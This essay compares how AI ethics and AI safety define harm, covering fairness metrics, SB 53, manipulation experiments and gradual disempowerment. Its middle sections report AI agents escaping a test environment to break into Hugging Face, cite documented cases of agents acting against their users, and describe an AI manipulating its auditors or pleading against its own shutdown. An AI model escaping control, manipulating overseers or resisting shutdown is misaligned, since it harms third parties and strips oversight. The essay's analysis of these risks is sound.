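Narayanan uses hiring software to show how a system can pass a bias audit and still treat people badly, since it might be equally arbitrary toward every group. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate much higher scores when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf behind him. Employers mostly use such automated assessments for retail and call-center jobs, so the burden falls on people with low incomes. Comparing the applicants for a single job doesn't reveal that burden. Narayanan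 knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance.

*Fairness and Machine Learning*, which Narayanan co-wrote, treats fairness metrics as signs that something may be wrong rather than as targets for a system to meet. That seems right. ProPublica's numbers were a good reason to investigate how Florida courts used COMPAS, but equal numbers would not have shown that the courts were treating defendants justly.

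Capability scores have a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that harm also depends on who wants to attack, whom they choose and how well the victims defend themselves. A test can overstate the danger if real targets are harder to attack than simulated ones. It can also understate the danger. In the simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed, models got further when they had more computing power, with no sign of leveling off, so a model may fail a test only because the tester stopped too early.

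Anterola and colleagues report two estimates of the probability that Mythos Preview would complete an attack on a large firm. The simulation gave 60%. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages, which they took mostly from an earlier study of ransomware, gave 8.4%. They use the higher figure and don't explain the sevenfold difference. Using the lower one would reduce the added harm from ransomware against large firms from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

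Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough models of harm may still be good enough for choosing between safeguards, since two models that disagree about the damage can still agree on which safeguard would prevent most of it. But that agreement has to come from evidence. Anterola and colleagues rank ways of releasing an AI model by how dangerous they are, and their order is plausible, but it follows directly from multipliers they chose themselves: 2 for freely downloadable models, 1 for public access and between 0.001 and 0.09 for vetted customers. Checking whether vetting works that well would require data on how often criminals get through it.

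## What does each conception of harm miss?

An accurate measurement can still miss the harm that matters if it rests on too narrow an idea of harm. Each field's omissions are clearest in the cases the other field considers most important. Comparing groups reveals little about a system that treats everyone badly, or about an attack on a company. Adding up expected losses does not show who suffers them, and a law that counts only large disasters leaves out small harms, however many there are.

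### Equal treatment that is still unjust

Narayanan uses the word "precrime" for jailing defendants before trial because of a risk score such as COMPAS, and mentions two objections to it. The first is that jailing someone to prevent a crime he may never commit fails to respect him as a person who can choose not to commit it. The second is that it shifts the purpose of criminal justice from rehabilitating people to keeping them out of the way. Both objections concern what the state owes every defendant, so equal error rates for Black and white defendants would answer neither. Disparity metrics miss these objections because they only compare defendants with one another.

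Defining harm as unequal treatment of groups also misses the harm to people who cannot appeal a decision. In the 2010s the Netherlands used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the Dutch cabinet to resign in 2021. Someone falsely accused of fraud needs a way to correct the record, even if the system wrongly accuses other groups just as often.

A useless tool can pass fairness tests. An employer who tosses a coin for each applicant selects about half of every group, and about half of the qualified people in every group, so the coin satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. Narayanan has called some automated hiring tools elaborate random number generators. He thinks they still harm applicants, mainly by demeaning them, since their prospects depend on performing for a machine and guessing which tricks will earn a good score. Much of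 the wrong seems to lie in pretending that the selection isn't arbitrary. An openly announced lottery would be just as arbitrary, but applicants wouldn't have to perform tasks such as popping virtual balloons in a game to enter it.

Testing an algorithm can even miss a disparity between groups. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups.

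People who work on fairness can reply that they had good reasons to choose a narrow target, because campaigning for the enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law is easier than winning new legislation. Narayanan credits the movement with some successes, such as getting British police to change a tool that critics said disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighborhoods. But he also points out that vendors of hiring software advertise that they have passed bias audits. His criticism applies mostly to the formal wing of AI ethics.

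### Harm without a disadvantaged group

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated without human direction, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the attack ended. It said none of its own customers' data was affected.

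A disparity metric would show no harm here, because the main victim was a company and the agents didn't treat one social group worse than another. An ethics researcher could fairly reply that computer-crime law already protects companies, and that AI ethics was never meant to cover every harm.

The intrusion weakens the charge that AI safety deals only with hypothetical harms, because agents evaded their developer's control and attacked an outsider that had not agreed to take part in any test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

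None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The count of 44 incidents also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how often agents behaved as intended. Outsiders know less about the intrusion than they could, because OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, though the whole episode lasted two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Still, critics can no longer call loss of control hypothetical, as they can extinction.

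### What a total leaves out

The hiring example showed that the system with fewer wrongful rejections in total could be worse for the smaller group. Rationing scarce vaccines raises the same problem. According to a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, cited by Narayanan, vaccinating the most socially active people first would save vastly more lives than vaccinating the oldest first. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore prefer that policy. But many people think society has a special duty to its frailest members, which a count of deaths leaves out.

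Expected loss also requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one for freedom and public safety. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to construct one by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents found even short jail stays so harmful that a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify defendants who pose that much risk.

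In a simplified example, suppose people think a month in jail is as bad as being robbed, and that 20 of the 100 defendants with the highest risk scores would each commit one robbery within a month if released. Jailing all 100 for that month would prevent 20 robberies but do as much harm as 100, five times the harm it prevents. Calculating expected loss reveals this harm, which a disparity metric would miss because the result would be the same even if the tool made equal errors for every race. But if the 100 defendants would have committed 150 robberies, the calculation would favor jailing them all, even though the objection to punishing people for crimes they haven't committed would be just as strong.

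Insult is harder to price. An economist could ask job applicants how much they would pay to have a person interview them instead of a machine. Poorer applicants, whom these tools mostly screen, would offer less because they have less, so the insult to them would count for less in the total. Exclusion can drop out of the total altogether. If one applicant's loss is another's gain, the two cancel out, even when the same people lose every time.

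Defenders of expected loss can reply that governments have to compare unlike things anyway, and that people can at least dispute a price that is stated explicitly. Narayanan partly agrees. He favors more cost–benefit analysis of automated decisions, provided that analysts consider who gains and who loses and don't covertly build in their own values. Defenders can also reply that the distribution of harm hardly matters in an extinction, since nobody is spared. This helps explain why the researchers most worried about extinction have paid little attention to distribution, but it doesn't excuse ignoring it in smaller disasters, which some people survive much more easily than others.

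### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, shows what disappears when legislators set a threshold. According to the copy of the law in an online archive, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

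- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some invented cases show how these conditions combine.

| Outcome | Single incident? | Conduct on the list? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
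|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps terrorists make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weapon kills 40 people, injures nobody else and damages little property | Yes | Yes | No |
| A medical chatbot gives thousands of patients a dangerous dose on one afternoon | Arguably | Probably not | Probably not |
| An unsupervised agent steals $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds | No | Yes | No |

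The thefts add up to $2 billion, twice the threshold. Real fraud has a similar pattern. According to figures in Anterola and colleagues, the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 reporting $16.6 billion in losses, or about $19,000 per complaint. If unsupervised AI agents had committed all those crimes in separate incidents, the losses would have totaled more than 16 times the threshold, but probably none of the crimes would have met the definition.

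The single-incident threshold excludes small frauds, but a complete sum of expected losses would include every one of them. Someone who accepts AI safety's way of counting harm therefore has a reason to object to the threshold.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion mention neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Developers could therefore leave unreported the kind of warning that AI safety researchers want governments to have.

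Legislators chose these limits knowingly. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In 2024 the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. In its analysis of the successor, *SB 53* (2025), the committee calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists concessions to opponents, such as dropping independent audits and making some kinds of incident reportable only if they actually cause harm. The committee also names bias, privacy violations, environmental damage and lost jobs among the AI risks that have already had real-world effects.

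Supporters can therefore say that SB 53 was meant to fill a particular gap without burdening smaller companies, and that other laws deal with discrimination and pollution. The bill had backing from labor and civil society groups as well as AI safety groups and Anthropic. The supporters' argument is good where other laws do cover the remaining harms, but weaker for the million small thefts, because prosecutors might find nobody who intended them.

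### What counts as an accident

Technical AI safety also has a narrow focus. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident by comparing what a system did with what its designer intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe test this approach on real failures and find that the causes often lie outside the system itself.

One of the original problems was safe exploration, or preventing harm while a system is still learning. The Uber car that killed a woman in 2018 was on a test drive, and its human operator was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior afterwards but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the automatic steering but had come to rely on it too much. Both companies had a safeguard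 that failed because of how people used it.

Another problem was avoiding side effects, the unplanned damage a system does while pursuing its goal. Raji and Dobbe object that the damage is sometimes a known consequence of what the company wants. They cite the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' viewing records. The data that made more accurate recommendations possible also put customers' privacy at risk. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have given way to its customers if American law didn't protect video records unusually well.

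A third problem, scalable oversight, concerns goals that take too much time or money to check often. A cancer center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patients' records, so they trained it on medical guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer after a trial with 55 patients, but only four of them had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's predictions. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient, so the tool remained a hazard but harmed no patients.

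AI safety researchers can reply that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* never claimed to cover all harm. It set out to highlight a few problems "ready for experimentation today", and a company's safety culture is harder to experiment on than a learning algorithm. That justifies the paper's choice of topic, but it doesn't make the technical solutions sufficient. Older safety engineering can also account for the Uber and Tesla cases, since its investigators routinely look for management failures. The Netflix case is a more serious challenge because the contest might have been a complete success from the company's point of view.

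### Does talk of catastrophe hide present harm?

Some critics go further and claim that AI safety worsens present harms by distracting people from them. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

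In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI's existential risks changes public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated, among other things, how likely AI was to cause a given problem and how significant the effect would be.

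The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group. The table gives the changes in those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (US, 3,000 people) | Study 2 (US and UK, 3,000) | Study 3 (US, 4,800) |
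|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur, 1–10 | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly distinguishable from chance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. The one result that supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). It did not reappear in Study 3. A calculation from that study's published figures rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points with 95% confidence. But Study 3 included nobody from Britain, so it can't show whether British participants contributed to the earlier fall.

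Every group in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Months of similar coverage might have a different effect. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, so they may not represent the wider public.

The experiments cannot show whether talk of catastrophe affects funding or policy. People can rate two dangers 9 out of 10 without choosing between them, but a foundation with money for one grant has to choose, and a legislature has limited time for hearings. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the study is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves these institutional questions open. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually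 complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Evidence about institutions is hard to interpret because so much changed at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the distraction argument, which claims that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush to develop AI made people worry about extinction. Häggström cites an early finding that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the open letter of March 2023, but ChatGPT, released a few months before the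 letter, could explain those gains too. SB 53 doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows whether California would have passed a law on discrimination in its place.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, worries that the word "safety" limits which remedies people consider, even when a policy addresses present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, covered housing and work as well as the most advanced models. Chen fears that such policies lead to standards and audits but leave surveillance and workers' weak position untouched. As a precedent, Chen cites the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that this promise made police violence look legitimate as long as officers followed procedure, so reformers ended up modernizing the police. The analogy shows how a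 narrow remedy could displace a broader one, but Chen offers no evidence that this has happened with AI.

Narayanan, who used to regard the fairness community as his intellectual home, makes a similar accusation against AI ethics. He calls bias audits of hiring software "a bandage for a bandage". He argues that employers use the software to avoid admitting that they don't know how to pick good workers, and that an audit then draws attention to the software's bias instead of the broken hiring process. He concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. It is also hard to test whether warnings about extinction delay action on discrimination.

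## Is manipulation by AI a harm on both conceptions?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety each overlook harms that matter to the other group, but both condemn manipulation, for different reasons. AI ethicists usually object that a manipulator interferes with how someone makes decisions, which wrongs her even if she loses nothing else. AI safety researchers see manipulation as a dangerous ability that somebody could use to harm many people, or that an AI system could use to escape human control.

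### A wrong to the person

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". For example, a betting app might detect that a customer bets most recklessly late at night after a loss, and send her offers then. She may lose money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to her autonomy, her ability to run her own life.

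Suppose an app uses a woman's weakness to steer her into accepting a bet, and she wins. On the counterfactual account, the offer did her no harm on balance, because she is richer than she would have been without it. On Feinberg's account, it may have harmed her anyway, if she has an interest in making her own decisions. Someone who rejects both answers can still say that the app's owner wronged her by exploiting her weakness.

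This account is unusual in AI ethics because the victim needn't belong to a disadvantaged group. Everyone has weaknesses that a company with enough data could find. But in *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser and colleagues call respect for individual autonomy a bedrock principle of liberal democracy, so they see manipulation as a threat to society as well as to its immediate victims.

A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical research could show whether manipulative technology reduces anyone's autonomy. If that is right, lost autonomy is one more effect to measure, and some manipulation won't cause it. The wrong of manipulation would then have to lie in how the manipulator treats the victim. This is plausible, since people resent learning that someone exploited their weaknesses even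 when it did them no harm.

### A dangerous capability

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a capability threshold like those AI companies use for weapons and hacking. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the category and requires that misuse "could reasonably result in large scale harm". Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory.

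The framework therefore doesn't cover one salesman who tricks one customer, however badly he treats her. Google says the framework complements its other policies on responsible AI, so the omission doesn't imply that his conduct is acceptable.

AI safety researchers also worry about manipulation by the system itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI system with misaligned objectives could sway the people responsible for auditing it. Google's framework places harmful manipulation under misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use a model. It handles misalignment separately, with thresholds for abilities such as stealth. But a model that could change voters' opinions for a client might also persuade an auditor to drop a correct suspicion, so a test for one danger is relevant to the other.

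### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Neither account deals much with systems that learn to manipulate people when nobody wanted them to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues focus on this case in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They find that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements, each hard to measure.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For a video recommender, one arrow runs from today's recommendation to the user's tastes tomorrow, and another runs from those tastes to the time she spends watching, which is the system's reward. Because this path from action to reward passes through her tastes, the system has an incentive to change them. For example, it might draw her into a long series that she keeps watching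 only because she has already spent many hours on it.

An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model may pick up manipulative phrases from novels without being rewarded for using them, and a recommender with an incentive to manipulate users may have too little data to learn how. Removing incentives could still prevent much manipulation. For instance, designers might train a recommender as if its choices had no effect on users' tastes.

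Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. This element is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as when a system trying random actions happens to hit on a manipulative one. A tester could change the user's circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence over her. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it a definition should require.

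Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. On Carroll and colleagues' view, someone who is aware of the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who is aware of it but doesn't accept it has been coerced. This division seems to leave out manipulation that people are aware of. Suppose a collector for a charity makes a man feel selfish until he gives. He knows what she is doing, resents it and pays anyway. She hasn't persuaded him with good reasons, and she hasn't coerced him, since he could easily have refused. Most people would call this manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reasonably treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

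A definition can also require that the goal be hidden, rather than the method. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from her. Under this definition, a user might notice every emotional appeal and still be manipulated, because she doesn't know what the appeals are for.

The remaining element is harm. If manipulation has to be harmful, it may not include policies that register people as organ donors unless they object. These policies rely on inertia, but many people approve of them because donated organs save lives. Deciding whether a change in someone is harmful also requires a baseline, because people's opinions change even without manipulation. A recommender might be compared with a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform, and each comparison could give a different answer.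 Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That would include software that chooses math exercises to help a student learn, even though it has to influence her to be useful.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind try to distinguish persuasion, manipulation and deception clearly enough to test for them. They use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behavior. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, is open about its goal and leaves people free to examine the argument. Manipulation bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

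Manipulation doesn't require a lie. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but hearing about them makes flying seem more dangerous than it is.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for herself. It does outcome harm only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her. A failed attempt to trick a pensioner out of her savings does only process harm. If she instead loses them by following an honest adviser's sound recommendation, the outcome is bad but she has not been manipulated.

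The paper's "process harm" is close to what many philosophers would call a wrong, so it starts from much the same objection as Susser and colleagues. Yet the paper comes from a company whose safety framework focuses on severe outcomes. Its approach also differs from the EU's ban on manipulative AI, which applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely.

### Experiments on persuasion

The largest experiments measure persuasion without separating honest influence from manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average,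 and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

Personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, though many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring arguments to each individual. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Further training designed for persuasion could matter more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and always sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

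Models were also more persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the result for facts and evidence is less encouraging for rational persuasion than it sounds.

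The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters, some of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted people's agreement, relative to a control group that discussed a neutral subject with ChatGPT.

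| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still outperformed them. It normally sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

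It is unclear whether a flood of claims persuades people or overwhelms them. The number of claims predicted how much people's opinions changed better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. This looks less like rational persuasion than one would expect from the word "facts". But opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well in proportion as the human one. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human effect was no longer detectable.

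In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21 pence more than people in the control group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations the researchers asked about, from useful information to anticipated regret. These ratings can't show whether the AI manipulated anyone, because people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation highly.

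The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change the minds of paid participants in text conversations. Outside a study, few people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot, and a skilled persuader who already has someone's trust might do better than the strangers in these experiments did.

### Experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation directly, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants chose between positions on a public policy, between a safe and a risky investment fund, or between two invented food supplements. One group discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative techniques. Another group talked with the same model when it had the hidden goal but had been told not to deceive. A control group read cards that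 also favored one side.

The results are odds ratios. In the finance study, 316 people in the group with the manipulative model moved much further toward the fund they already preferred and 328 didn't, so the odds were 316 ÷ 328 = 0.96. In the group that read cards, the odds were 99 ÷ 489 = 0.20. Dividing the unrounded odds gives a ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the model and the cards worked equally well.

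| Subject and the model's instructions | Strengthened existing view | Switched sides | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, told to manipulate | 1.46 | 2.10 | 1.25 |
| Policy, hidden goal only | 1.39 | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| Finance, told to manipulate | 4.76 | 3.44 | 1.52 |
| Finance, hidden goal only | 3.53 | 3.05 | 1.38 |
| Health, told to manipulate | 1.04 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Health, hidden goal only | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

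The effect on spending was clearly distinguishable from chance only in finance. The health results may be low partly because the cards in that study, written as reviews by other users, were themselves unusually convincing.

Most of these ratios don't isolate manipulation, since a model with a hidden goal can also persuade people with good arguments. Comparing the two AI groups isolates it better, because only their instructions differed. In the health study, 55% of those who could switch sides did so when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only the goal. For public policy, the instructions made no significant difference to any outcome.

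In the policy study, the researchers also counted attempts at manipulation. Another language model searched the replies for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming an out-group, sowing doubt about other sources, sowing doubt about the user's own perceptions, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The first model used these techniques more than three times as often, with no detectable extra effect. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief. They may have backfired, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

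The count of attempts is somewhat uncertain, because the labels of the model that did the counting matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but those of human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. Tests without human participants can count attempts but can't show that anyone would fall for them. *CogManip* (2026), for example, scored 13 models on manipulation by having GPT-4o play the user and judge the conversation. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their own participants with simulated ones, the rate of replies with manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5%, which they attribute mainly to differences in how real and simulated people behave.

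### A companion chatbot that won't say good night

Akbulut and colleagues name companionship as a setting that still needs testing. The developer of a companion app might train its chatbot to keep people talking. Without the developer ever asking for manipulation, the chatbot could learn that some users stay longer if it answers "good night" by complaining that it will be lonely. Users can see this appeal to guilt, but they don't know that training rewarded the chatbot for the extra minutes.

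Rosa stays for ten more minutes, enjoys them and sleeps well. On Susser and colleagues' account, she has a complaint because the app used her kindness to steer her. An analyst who adds up losses would record none. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want from a system, and afterwards whether they approve of its influence. If Rosa had told the app that she wanted to stop at eleven, its plea would have worked against her stated wish, which would support her complaint without any evidence that she is worse off. If she had asked the app to keep her up and later approved of the plea, her complaint would be much weaker.

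Suppose the app has a million users, of whom 50,000 are severely lonely. Because of the plea, 5,000 of the lonely users and 5,000 of the others lose enough sleep to affect their health. A later version learns to plead only with the lonely. It harms the same 5,000 lonely users and nobody else, so the number of people harmed falls from 10,000 to 5,000 and no user is worse off than before.

An analyst who minimizes expected loss would prefer the second version. Many AI ethics researchers would find it more disturbing because it singles out the people least able to resist, and its choice of targets is also better evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But if every plea wrongs the person who receives it, the first version wrongs a million people and the second only 50,000. Anyone who ranks the second version as worse must therefore hold that exploiting people because they are vulnerable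 is a more serious wrong than treating everyone equally badly, though neither version is acceptable merely because the other is worse.

Experiments provide little evidence about who is most vulnerable. In the 2026 persuasion study, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed), but broadly similar across most groups. None of these studies was designed to test people who were isolated or ill, and no ethical experiment could expose them to serious harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* therefore measures short-term changes in belief, although it raises concerns about consequences such as psychosis and self-harm.

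The two fields would also test the app differently. Someone concerned with the wrong to each user would only need to find the pleas in the transcripts, while someone concerned with total harm would need to know how much sleep people lost. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulation attempts is a poor guide to their effects, so neither test can replace the other. For example, a developer could delete every plea and keep people up just as late by always ending stories at an exciting moment.

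The app probably wouldn't cross Google's threshold, because its developer is a company seeking engagement rather than a threat actor, and bedtime isn't a high-stakes context. That would change if a government took over the app before an election and used the friendships to move votes, or if the chatbot pleaded with an engineer who was about to shut it down. The wrong to the engineer would be much like the wrong to Rosa, but the possible loss could be vastly greater. An AI safety researcher would have nearly as much reason to worry if the chatbot used no manipulation and persuaded the engineer by openly arguing for its own survival with accurate reasons.

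## Is human disempowerment a harm on both conceptions?

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice in everything may lose control of her life, even if the chatbot is always honest and never manipulates her. Researchers call this disempowerment, and they use the same word when citizens lose power to companies and governments, and when humanity loses control of its future to AI systems. People in both AI ethics and AI safety object to such losses, but they disagree about whether losing power is bad in itself or only because of its consequences.

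### Individuals, publics and humanity

A person disempowers herself in the first sense if, for example, she asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and does whatever it recommends. Ethicists who write about autonomy raised this concern, and AI companies have begun to measure this kind of behavior. The critical wing of AI ethics has mostly written about publics and groups, such as workers who take orders from software they can't question, or neighborhoods that police watch with cameras nobody there agreed to. AI safety researchers write about humanity's loss of control. They long pictured a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, but some now worry more about a slow transfer of power.

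One kind of disempowerment can occur without the others. A dictator whose AI systems obey him perfectly has disempowered the public, but a human is still in charge. A man who lets a chatbot write all his love letters may still live in a healthy democracy. The fields have also borrowed from each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a safety textbook chapter, counts both concentration of power and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, as systemic risks.

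### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever plots against it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
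3. If AI takes over the work and thought, the systems no longer depend on people, and people's deliberate acts lose much of their force.
4. Where a system already rewards behavior that is bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

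The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their labor. If AI did the labor, companies would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would not show that the danger had passed.

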